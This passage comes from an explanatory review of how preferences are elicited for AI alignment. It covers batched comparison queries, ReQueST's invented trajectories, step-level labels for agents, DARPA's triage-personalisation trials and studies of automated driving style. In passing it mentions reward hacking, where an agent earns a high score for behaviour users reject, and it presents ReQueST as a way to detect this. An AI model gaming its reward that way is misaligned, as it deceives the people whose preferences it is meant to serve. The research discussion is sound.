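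The queries came in batches of ten. Choosing them one at a time makes better use of each answer, but finding the next pair took an average of 36 seconds in the driving task and 46 in the tossing task. Participants had complained about the wait in an earlier study, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), which started from demonstrations and refined the result with comparisons. Choosing ten at a time from a stock of ready-made pairs cut the average to about three seconds per query. Batches also let several people answer at once, if they share the same preferences.

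The drawback is that no answer within a batch can influence the other nine queries, and the ten most informative pairs may be almost the same question. One remedy is to shortlist 200 informative pairs, find the two that are most alike, discard the less informative of them, and repeat until ten remain. Another gives every possible batch a probability that rises with the informativeness of its queries and falls with their similarity. For a batch of two, in the simplest setting, this is

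$$P(\text{batch of } i \text{ and } j) \propto (q_i\, q_j)^2 \times (1 - S_{ij}^2)$$

where q is a query's information gain and S runs from nearly 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. Two copies of the same query therefore have no chance of sharing a batch. In tests with 100 randomly generated reward functions per task, and simulated users who never made a mistake, this second method learned fastest in four tasks out of five.

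The ten real people answered queries that the researchers chose with the first method, using volume removal to measure informativeness. The researchers judged that 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing. They judged this by looking at the behaviour that the learned weights produced, rather than by testing the weights on new choices. Volume removal tends to produce some hard questions, so a better measure might have needed fewer queries.

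Nearly everyone's inferred driving preferences were similar, which is less impressive given that the researchers had told them all to aim for safe and efficient driving. Of the two exceptions, one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses, and thought them acceptable to keep up speed. The second person's answers therefore partly reflect a misreading of the screen, which the software could not distinguish from a preference for risk.

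In the tossing task, people could choose their own target, and their preferences differed much more. Most wanted the distant basket and three wanted the near one. Some of those who wanted the distant basket preferred landing in the near one to missing both, while others preferred a long throw that missed both, because it was at least an attempt at the right basket. The weights reflected this distinction, which a designer would be unlikely to think of. One group's weights stayed uncertain because its members didn't know how to compare throws that fell between the baskets.

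The ready-made pairs in these experiments came from random actions, so a typical trajectory showed bad driving or a bad throw. Biyik and colleagues point out that comparisons between poor trajectories can still identify the reward function, as long as the pairs cover a wide enough range of features. Learning can therefore start even if neither the person nor the software can do the task well.

### Getting more out of each question

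The simplest addition is a button for "about equal". Without it, a person who can't decide has to guess, and the software treats the guess as a preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found that the button reduced wrong answers in their simulations. It also fixes the flaw in volume removal, because identical options no longer get the top score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

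Another approach is to ask why a person made a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to their comparison queries. They treated the answers as further noisy evidence about the same reward function and combined both kinds of answer in one posterior. This learned faster than comparisons alone in simulation, and they then ran a laboratory study of driving style. In the merging example, a question about features would add little, because C beats A only on the gap and the reason for choosing it is obvious. Such a question is more useful when two drives differ in their gaps, their braking and how closely they follow the lane, since any of the three could explain the choice.

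A designer can get a similar benefit by controlling what varies. *Asking Easy Questions* includes a term that favours pairs where one feature differs much more than the rest, on the theory that people can interpret such pairs more easily. An observer of ordinary driving rarely sees such a clear contrast, because a driver who leaves a bigger gap usually also goes slower and arrives later. Varying mainly one feature works well for a feature like speed, where the software may not know whether the person wants more or less of it. In the merging example, however, everyone wants a bigger gap if it takes no extra time, so a pair that differed only in the gap would be easy to judge but would reveal almost nothing.

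A pair where one option is better in every respect has the same problem. The option that opened up when another driver flashed their headlights (0.7 on both features) beats manoeuvre B on each feature, so it scores higher under all three candidates, and asking the owner to choose between them would yield about 0.002 bits. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, filter out such options before they reach the user. Their users compare whole policies, which the software describes by a few meaningful attributes, such as how easily a person could intervene. An evolutionary algorithm uses the latest preference estimates to generate new policies for the next questions. The result matched users' preferences better and needed fewer queries, but the users were synthetic, in two simulated environments. A study with real users might keep a few obviously dominated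 options, because real people sometimes pick the worse option by mistake and these questions are an easy way to check whether they are paying attention.

All of this assumes that the right reward function is a weighted sum of features, which often isn't true. An owner may want about two seconds between her car and the next one, and dislike four seconds as much as one. No single weight on the gap can express that, because a weighted sum always treats more of a feature as better, or always as worse. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes only that trajectories with similar features earn similar rewards. It can represent a preference for the middle of a range, and it is less certain about trajectories far from those the person has judged.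 Because it makes fewer assumptions, it has to learn more from the person's answers.

### Judging unsafe behaviour without performing it

Simulated scenarios let the software ask about things that have never happened, which is their most distinctive advantage. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why this is useful with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. A person who wants to minimise deaths and a person who refuses to divert harm onto anyone will act identically when one of the tracks is empty, so their everyday behaviour might never reveal the difference. To tell them apart, the software has to construct the rare case in which they would choose differently.

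ReQueST learns preferences in three stages. First, the software records the agent moving at random and uses the recordings to learn a model that predicts how the environment responds to each action. Second, it uses the model to invent trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn a reward function by predicting those labels, and the software uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The second stage repeats until the user is satisfied. Third, the agent plans using the learned reward function.

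ReQueST invents trajectories with four different aims:

- **Maximum uncertainty.** The networks disagree most about these, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- **Maximum predicted reward.** These expose reward hacking, where an agent collects a high score for behaviour that the user would reject. If the networks have got something badly wrong, the user sees it here, before anyone deploys the agent.
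- **Minimum predicted reward.** These look unsafe to the networks, and give the user a chance to confirm or correct where danger begins.
- **Maximum novelty.** These differ most from anything that the user has labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' uncertainty is a poor guide.

Left to itself, the search might invent trajectories that no car could follow or that no person could make sense of. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

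$$\text{query} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here τ is a trajectory, J is its score for one of the four aims, and p is its probability under the learned model. A high λ keeps the queries realistic, while a low λ allows stranger queries that may be more informative.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started in the corner near the goal during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test. The comparison methods were limited to questions about places the agent had visited. They never learned about the trap, and 75% of their runs ended in it. With ReQueST, the reward function identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. ReQueST also did better than the alternatives on a car-racing game where the only input was images.

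The navigation result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers placed the trap where ordinary exploration would hardly ever reach it. They acknowledge this about one of their tests, which they call a sanity check. The navigation task also needed λ set to zero, so that a query could put the agent anywhere on the map, whereas in the racing game the most realistic queries worked best. A real driver would probably need realistic queries too. The users in these experiments were programs that labelled every step correctly, even in blurry or impossible scenes that a person might not be able to interpret.

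ReQueST also leaves some danger, because the agent may enter unsafe states while it moves at random in the first stage. Reddy and colleagues reply that this happens only once, since the model can be reused for any number of later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random movement. The second reply matters more for cars, because a car company would start from crash records and a physics simulator, and neither requires deliberate crashes. Triage researchers likewise describe casualties to a medic instead of waiting for real ones.

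### Supervising single steps

A comparison between two whole trajectories doesn't show which moment decided the preference. An owner who prefers one ten-second merge to another may have disliked only how the car braked in the fourth second of the one she rejected. ReQueST avoids this ambiguity by collecting a label for every step. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language-model agents that plan their days, remember events and talk to one another in a simulated town.

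The SIMPREF interface pauses a simulated character at each decision and shows the annotator the character's knowledge, memories and goal. A language model proposes three ways to continue. The annotator picks one or writes a better one, and the simulation resumes. The decisions cover what the character does and says, as well as internal steps that nobody watching the simulation would see, such as judging how important a memory is. Eight software engineers worked through 30 social events in four weeks. Pairing each choice with every option the annotator passed over gave 57,239 pairs, which implies about 28,000 decisions.

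Gao and colleagues asked the annotators to judge whether a step was feasible, fitted what the character knew, suited the time and place, and advanced the character's goal, rather than to express their own preferences. They describe this as decision competence, in contrast to social taste. If a character has to host a coffee tasting at three o'clock, inviting people is a competent step and wandering off is not, whether or not the annotator likes coffee. By contrast, a car's owner who prefers waiting for a space to cutting in is choosing between equally competent steps. SIMPREF therefore offers a way to collect answers about individual steps, but its data don't show what a particular person wants. They also can't show how much competent people disagree, because only one annotator judged each step.

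Gao and colleagues trained three small language models on the data in two stages. In the first, the models learned to reproduce the steps that annotators had accepted, a method called behaviour cloning. In the second, they learned from the contrast between accepted and rejected steps. Two larger language models then scored the results on ten new events from 1 to 5. For the smallest model, the score for consistency with the event's requirements rose from 1.79 to 2.93 after the first stage, then fell slightly to 2.89 after the second. Characters controlled by people scored 3.41. Averaged over the three models, the second stage helped characters appear in the right place but added little on most other measures. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying what the annotators had accepted. Because language models did the scoring, people still need to check even the larger gains.

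## What happened when triage scenarios were used to fit AI to individual medics?

Since 2023, several research teams have used scenario elicitation to fit AI to individual military medics as part of In the Moment, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the Moment is about how competent people differ, whereas SIMPREF's annotators judged which steps were competent. For example, experienced medics who can treat only one of two badly wounded soldiers disagree about whether to choose the one closer to death or the one more likely to survive.

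DARPA wanted decisions like this because experts can't agree on the correct answers, so an algorithm can't be tested in the usual way, by comparing its answers with correct ones. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, contrasted these decisions with those of a self-driving car, where he thought traffic rules could settle right and wrong, though they don't settle the merge behind the lorry, where all three manoeuvres are legal. He borrowed his solution from medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. In the Moment would put trusted experts and an algorithm through the same scenarios to find where the algorithm's decisions fell among the experts'.

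Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA hypothesises in its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that adapts to them individually.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists each organization's role. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the AI, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on ethics, law and policy. This division of roles should keep the builders from evaluating their own systems, although staff from Kitware and Raytheon BBN are among the co-authors of the latest evaluation results.

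### From a medic's answers to a profile

A medic first works through a scripted series of events on a computer. In an example probe from *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), she sees two casualties and five possible courses of action. The probe measures a decision-maker attribute called volume of life, which is how strongly she favours saving as many people as possible. A high scorer treats the casualties with the best chance of survival, while a low scorer treats the most critical. Another attribute, quality of life, is how strongly she favours casualties who are expected to function well afterwards. She also fills in psychometric questionnaires on traits such as risk aversion.

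In the original method, experts score each possible answer for the attribute. If a medic picks an answer scored 0.8, that counts as one observation of 0.8. Unlike the calculation for the merging car, this method ignores the options that were turned down. Yet choosing an answer scored 0.8 suggests a strong tendency if the alternatives scored 0.1 and 0.2, and is much weaker evidence of one if they scored 0.7 and 0.9.

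Her scores will vary from probe to probe. Cohn and colleagues describe a medic who first treats casualties with good odds and then, once enough of them are safe, turns to the critical ones. Her preference for saving lives hasn't changed, but an average of her scores would hide the pattern. They therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, using a technique called kernel density estimation. It places a small bump at each observed score and averages the bumps:

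$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here n is the number of answers, x<sub>i</sub> is the score of answer i, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve) and h is its width. The width hardly matters with hundreds of answers, but it matters a great deal with six or twelve, because narrow bumps mostly reflect the particular questions and wide ones make all medics look alike.

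Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used far fewer and relied on the smoothing to compensate. Smoothing gives a usable curve, but it can't add information about the medic beyond what her answers contain.

### Scoring the match

The AI answers the same kind of probes, which gives it a distribution of its own. To compare the two, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a medic's distribution P and an AI's distribution Q, it is

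$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

where M is the average of P and Q. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to show you one of the medic's decisions or one of the AI's. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the decision gives you about whose it was. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, so subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score where higher is better.

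The table compares an imaginary medic with three AIs, after sorting their answers into low (0), middle (0.5) and high (1) on volume of life.

| Decision-maker | Low | Middle | High | Average | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Similar AI | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Opposite AI | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| AI that always takes the middle answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.61 |

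The divergence measure easily picks out the similar AI, but it also puts the opposite AI closer to the medic than the AI that always compromises is, because it treats low, middle and high as unrelated categories even though middle is nearer to high than low is. Smoothing reduces this problem because bumps at neighbouring scores overlap.

Kitware (2025) used a simpler score, one minus the difference between the AI's average and the target value. This score would rank these three AIs more sensibly, but it ignores variation, so an AI that gave an answer worth 0.8 every time would match this medic perfectly. Cohn and colleagues tried single-number targets in a small internal test, and the scores fell between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions designed to match ideally. Using distributions as targets spread the scores out, and the team used them from then on. A wider spread makes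 it easier to detect differences between AIs, but it doesn't show that the score captures what medics care about.

### Setting a language model to match or oppose

To test whether a match matters, the researchers needed an AI they could set to a chosen profile. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using small open language models with no extra training. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (a tendency to favour patients who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries). They labelled the answers as high or low on an attribute. The model's instructions defined the attribute and described how a person high or low on it behaves.

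A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues sampled it ten times, five with instructions for the target and five with the opposite instructions. They added a vote for an answer each time the model gave it under the target instructions and subtracted one each time it gave it under the opposite instructions. For example, if the target is high fairness, the model might pick patient A over patient B three times out of five under the high-fairness instructions, but four times out of five under the low-fairness ones. A simple majority of the high-fairness answers would choose A. The weighted vote chooses B, because A's total is minus one and B's is plus one. This corrects for the model's tendency to pick A regardless of its instructions.

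The best model was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. When the target was low, it chose the matching answer 51% of the time without instructions, 76% with them and 86% with the weighted vote. The method did not work with every model. With the weighted vote, Falcon-7B matched low targets 49% of the time, up from 39% without instructions, but its accuracy on high targets fell from 61% to 47%. The labels came from the researchers, who had meant them to be obvious, so these figures measure how well a model follows a description of an attribute, not how well it predicts a real medic.

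In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) built open software for comparing ways to steer a model and tested it on the same scenarios. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When instructed to favor high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited his greater "moral merit".

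Instructions alone gave accuracies of 66% to 75% across four models, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. The unsteered models scored about 50%, because a model that ignores the target and always gives the same answer matches only one of the two targets, high or low. A separate model called Kaleido, which rates whether each option supports or opposes a given value, did best at 83% in its larger version, but it scored only 50% on fairness. The scores for single attributes are rough because some attributes have few scenarios (protocol focus has three).

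High and low settings are too coarse for a medic who falls in between. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. Simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. Researchers show the model a few worked examples to improve its ratings. Kitware measured a 31% average improvement in alignment score over an unsteered baseline, with gains on most but not all targets.

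Cohn and colleagues used a language model and a case-based system. The case-based system finds past triage decisions that similar decision-makers made about similar casualties, then adapts them. A medic then saw the decisions of several anonymous decision-makers, rated how much she trusted each one, and said whether she would delegate similar decisions to it. She didn't know which were AI and never saw an alignment score. If the hypothesis is right, she should prefer the ones that decide as she does.

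### The early studies

Before testing the hypothesis, Cohn and colleagues asked ten people, some of them without medical training, to make triage decisions in three scenarios. The team measured willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and concern for the mission. The answers formed clusters, which the team took as a sign of distinct decision-making styles. Ten people are enough to try out a method but not to establish that such styles exist, particularly since clusters can appear by chance in small samples.

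The first real test had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics, and used both text and virtual reality. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues attributed this to having too few probes for a detailed profile (about 12 per attribute), exposing the AI to too narrow a range of situations, and often giving participants information that wasn't clear enough for them to apply their usual strategies. These explanations are reasonable, but the link between alignment and trust could also be weak, and a study of 32 people could easily miss a weak link.

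For the next study, the researchers added an estimate of each casualty's injury severity, showed participants the options that the AI had rejected, and changed how they built distributions from small numbers of answers. They also cut each scenario to six probes, even though they had just concluded that 12 were too few. They argued that six were enough because the severity estimates made the choices clearer. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, we can't tell which one helped.

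Cohn and colleagues then replaced the experts' scores with a measure based on how people actually answered. They had a separate group complete both simple trade-off tasks and the realistic scenarios, and used the results to estimate how likely people with a given attribute value were to give each answer. They could then estimate a participant's attribute value from their answers. When they rescored the same data this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

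The new method is better in principle because it is in effect a choice model that the researchers measured instead of assumed, and it no longer depends on an expert's opinion of what an answer reveals. However, they developed it after seeing the poor result for quality of life, then applied it to the same participants. Trying a second method after the first disappoints will sometimes produce a link by chance. To rule that out, the researchers would need to fix the scoring method in advance and test it on a new group of participants.

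### A larger test in 2026

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report newer results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides for a talk. *Breakout Sessions* (2026), the timetable of the military health research conference MHSRS, lists the talk for 5 August 2026. The researchers recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and included 64 of the 75 in the analysis.

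These medics faced different attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far they prioritise patients with closer ties to their own unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far they put their own safety first when there may be danger.
- **Search or stay** is how far they favour looking for more casualties over treating the ones they have.

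The researchers measured each medic's attributes and chose the available AI targets that matched her most and least closely. She then rated the decisions of an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline that used no information about her. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 for several attributes combined (256 ratings from 64 people). Chance alone would rarely produce correlations this large in samples of this size (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001).

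The correlations are still small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The other 95% comes from everything else that affects a rating, such as how generously a medic uses the scale and how sensible a particular decision looked to her. If alignment and trust both follow bell curves, then of two ratings picked at random, the one for the better-aligned AI will be higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

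The design may make the link between alignment and trust look stronger than it would be in normal use. Showing medics their closest and most distant matches creates a wide range of alignment, which tends to raise a correlation. An army choosing between two fairly well-matched systems would probably see a smaller difference in trust.

When the medics had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is much more impressive than a correlation of 0.22, but the two results are compatible. Ratings vary because some people are more trusting than others, whereas a forced choice has the same person compare two decision-makers, so even a modest preference can show up consistently. Alignment also predicted which one a medic chose. Still, being preferred to an AI that knows nothing about the medic is a fairly weak test, and it doesn't show whether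 she would prefer the AI to another medic. DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a comparison, which would help show whether 85% is good enough.

McVay and colleagues did not measure volume of life or quality of life, so their study does not replicate the rescored one. It supports the general hypothesis with new people and new attributes, but the quality-of-life result still depends on the rescored data.

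### Virtual reality and the British trials

McVay and colleagues also put participants in a virtual emergency where they could move around and decide for themselves what to do, because scripted probes are of limited use if they only predict answers to more scripted probes. They list five kinds of behaviour that the attribute measurements predicted: treatment order, evacuation decisions, casualty tagging, proximity, and responses to a staged threat.

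This is potentially the most useful evidence in the programme, because it compares what medics say with something closer to what they do. But the slides give no effect sizes, so an attribute that accounted for half the differences in treatment order would be listed in the same way as one that accounted for 2%. The results show at most that the probes carry some information about how medics behave when they can act more freely. The casualties in virtual reality are also still simulated.

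British researchers have run similar trials with DARPA's equipment and methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes tests in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Each participant reviewed a lead medic's decisions and decided whether to delegate to that medic. The medic was actually an AI that either matched or opposed the participant's attributes, but participants learned that it was an AI only afterwards.

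Dstl gave no results, so these trials aren't yet evidence for or against the hypothesis. The results may be particularly informative when they appear, because the trials covered quality of life and number of lives saved as well as merit and affiliation, which would allow a new test of the link that Cohn and colleagues found only after rescoring.

DARPA is also testing whether the approach works outside medicine. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the programme's second phase extends it to cybersecurity, where people must balance confidentiality, data integrity and system availability.

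### Does trust show that the AI is aligned?

Medics trust an AI more when it is aligned with them, but the correlation is too small to infer alignment from trust. Each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, so a medic may easily trust an AI that matches her badly.

The choice of attributes weakens the inference further. DARPA has no fixed list of them and is looking for ones that predict trust. If researchers keep only those attributes, any link they find between alignment and trust is partly a result of that selection. An attribute could matter greatly to patients but have little effect on a medic's ratings. *From Talk to Triage*, a paper on alignment in particular contexts, proposes assessing an AI's values and actions while also considering how people trust and delegate to it. Keeping these assessments separate would at least reveal cases where people trust a poorly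 aligned AI or distrust a well-aligned one.

Matching an AI closely to a medic can also be undesirable. Hu and colleagues count favouring members of one's own group as a lack of fairness. McVay and colleagues measure a very similar tendency, which they call affiliation focus, and their AI can copy it. A medic who favours her own unit may well trust an AI more because it does the same, but her trust doesn't show whether the AI should favour that unit.

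International law limits how closely an AI may follow a medic's preferences. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded and sick soldiers receive treatment. It also forbids treating them worse because of their nationality, political opinions or similar characteristics. An AI that treated a lightly wounded member of the medic's unit before a badly wounded enemy would break this rule, even if it copied her preferences faithfully. If the thief and the person who tried to stop him were wounded soldiers, treating the less injured one first because he behaved better would also break the rule, since good behavior is not a medical reason.

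The rule is harder to apply when two casualties are equally urgent, as they are in Dstl's description of its affiliation question. The medic can't use urgency to choose whom to treat first. Membership of her unit still isn't a medical reason, so a neutral tie-break, such as treating the nearest casualty first, would be safer.

This exposes a weakness in the programme's premise that difficult decisions have no right answer. Medics can reasonably disagree about whether to treat the most critical casualty or the most survivable one, since there are medical reasons for both. They may also disagree about whether their own unit should come first, but that doesn't make both views acceptable. Quality of life is a harder case because a prognosis is medical information, yet Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI copying a medic's strong preference for good recovery could push patients with severe disabilities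 down the queue.

They answer that personalisation should stay within the limits of military doctrine and ethics, and should complement official standards without overriding them. They also want ethical and legal advice from the start of design. Human control is another safeguard, but only in some uses, because Turek expects the research to support both fully automated decisions and decisions that a person can override.

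To make those limits reliable, the software would have to apply them before it considers the medic's attributes. It could rank casualties by medical urgency and use her preferences only where the rules leave a choice. A weighted sum can't guarantee this, because a strong enough preference for her own unit could outweigh urgency. Cohn and colleagues gave their language model official triage guidance to consult, but a model can still fail to follow guidance it has been given. The medics in these studies rated AIs that matched them to varying degrees. A harder test would be whether medics who favour their own unit would still delegate to an AI that refuses to favour it.

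## What if a person's answers and actions disagree?

Combining a person's actions with her answers assumes that one reward function lies behind both. Suppose the owner of the merging car cuts in when she drives. The software later shows her two simulated rides, one that cuts in (A) and one that stays behind the lorry (C), and she picks C. Her driving suggests that she is in a hurry, but her answer suggests that she is cautious. Combining the two with β = 5 makes the even-handed candidate the most likely, at 58%. The car would therefore wait for a space, which she has neither done nor asked for.

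People's answers and actions often disagree. Several driving studies have found this by secretly recording how people drive and then letting them ride in a simulated car that drives the same way.

### Riding with a copy of yourself

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students drive a simulator made of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the same route, four times each: in their own style, more aggressively, more defensively, and in the style of another participant. Nobody told them that one of the drives was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot had recognised their own clumsy handling of the controls.

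The passengers rated each ride for comfort, safety, suitability for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also calculated how defensive each drive was from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. Nine of the 15 passengers preferred a style other than their own on at least one part of the route, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the passengers' own (p = 0.012).

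The difference was clear on only two of the four parts: changing lanes to pass a slow car while another approached fast, and turning left at traffic lights. On a third part, where the car ahead slowed down, several people had left more room when driving themselves than even the defensive car did, but preferred something a little bolder. One passenger thought the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own drive.

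On each part, 80% to 93% of passengers preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. In terms of defensiveness, the correlation between the style they preferred and the style they believed was theirs was 0.86. The correlation between their believed and actual styles was only 0.40, and 46% to 67% of passengers picked the wrong drive as theirs. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The ratings are also consistent with the reverse explanation, that passengers who enjoy a ride decide it must be theirs.

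Fifteen students, 12 of them under 25, are a narrow sample. The simulator didn't move, which may have weakened their sense of speed. The statistical test used about 60 data points from these 15 people, so the result is less certain than you would think from the p-value. The study offered only four styles, so it couldn't find the one each passenger would have liked best.

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) replayed people's own driving in a more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness. Software controlled the speed throughout, so the study compared only steering styles on a winding country road with oncoming lorries. The passive style cut corners only slightly and moved away from the lorries, the second style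 kept to the centre of the lane, and the sporty style cut corners sharply. The table gives the average ratings from the 32 people who finished.

| Steering style | Comfort (out of 10) | Standard deviation of comfort | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 1.41 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 1.62 | 3.89 |
| Passenger's own | 7.06 | 2.46 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 2.40 | 3.04 |

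People disagreed more about their own steering than about the passive style, so some probably did enjoy being driven the way they drive. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as theirs. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator before, so the replays may have scored badly partly because people steered more awkwardly than they would on a real road.

Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, gave 62 German drivers a questionnaire about their driving style and then measured how they drove a real car on country roads. The answers correlated only modestly with the measurements. Asking people how they drive is therefore a poor substitute for watching them drive, and it is also a different question from how they want to be driven.

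### Natural but not comfortable

People might still prefer human driving, even if they don't want a copy of their own. In *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues tested this with 24 people in the University of Leeds' motion-based simulator. The passengers experienced two recordings of other people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive, and the driving style of a neural network trained on ten drivers. They rated comfort on one day and naturalness, which the researchers defined as closeness to the passenger's own driving style, on another.

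Passengers found the defensive recording the most comfortable, and both recordings more natural than the network's driving. According to the paper's summary, both recordings were also more comfortable than the network. This holds for the ratings passengers gave during the ride, where the aggressive recording had a slight advantage over the network (p = 0.04), but their overall ratings afterwards showed no significant difference between those two (p = 0.49). The network planned only one second ahead and often changed speed, so the study provides little evidence about how a smoother machine would compare.

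Its most useful result for personalisation is that participants who scored high on a sensation-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive recording about as natural as the defensive one, but much less comfortable. They apparently recognised the aggressive style as close to their own driving, but didn't enjoy being driven that way.

Participants had also driven the route themselves. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues used recordings of those drives to measure how closely each automated style matched each passenger's own. Passengers were more comfortable when the car's speed was close to theirs, but less comfortable when its sudden sideways movements were close to theirs. All the similarity measures together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in comfort ratings. On this evidence, even an exact record of how a person drives would be a poor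 guide to which automated ride she would find comfortable.

### Newer studies

Some later experiments let people set the car's behaviour directly instead of rating a few ready-made styles. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people in a simulator to choose a following distance for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. Participants generally chose a larger gap than they had kept when driving manually, although the difference depended on their driving style.

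In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people used a touchscreen to adjust how an automated car drove on a simulated motorway. The resulting drives were slower and smoother than their own driving, with larger gaps and more central lane positions. Some of the difference may come from the control software, which could be smoother than a human at any setting. Everyone also drove first and rode second, so practice or fatigue could have influenced their choices.

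Shah and colleagues go further and describe people's preferences as often inversely related to how they drive, which would mean the boldest drivers tend to choose the most timid cars. Their similarity scores don't establish this, because if everyone chooses a car somewhat more cautious than their own driving, a driver can easily end up on opposite sides of the average in the two conditions. A bold driver may still choose a bolder car than a timid driver does, and her driving would then be useful evidence of what she wants once the software corrected for the general shift.

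The shift isn't always towards caution. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred an automated car that drove faster than they did, while those aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style. One explanation is that older people slow down to allow for slower reactions, which an automated car doesn't need to do. For their own study, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues took 27 people over 60 around Delft in a van that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. Their interviews support smooth, cautious driving that anticipates trouble. But the drivers had instructions to drive smoothly, so the passengers had no bolder ride to compare it with.

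These studies are small, and most took place in simulators. But they used different measures and came from several countries, and most found that people want a car to drive more calmly than they do. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that an owner necessarily wants her car to drive the way she does, but not to determine how much a designer should adjust her style.

### Two roles, one owner

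An owner who cuts in when driving but prefers to wait when she's a passenger isn't necessarily inconsistent. As a passenger, she no longer knows what the car is about to do and can't brake whenever she likes. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control.

The merging example can represent this by adding a term for unease, which grows as the gap shrinks:

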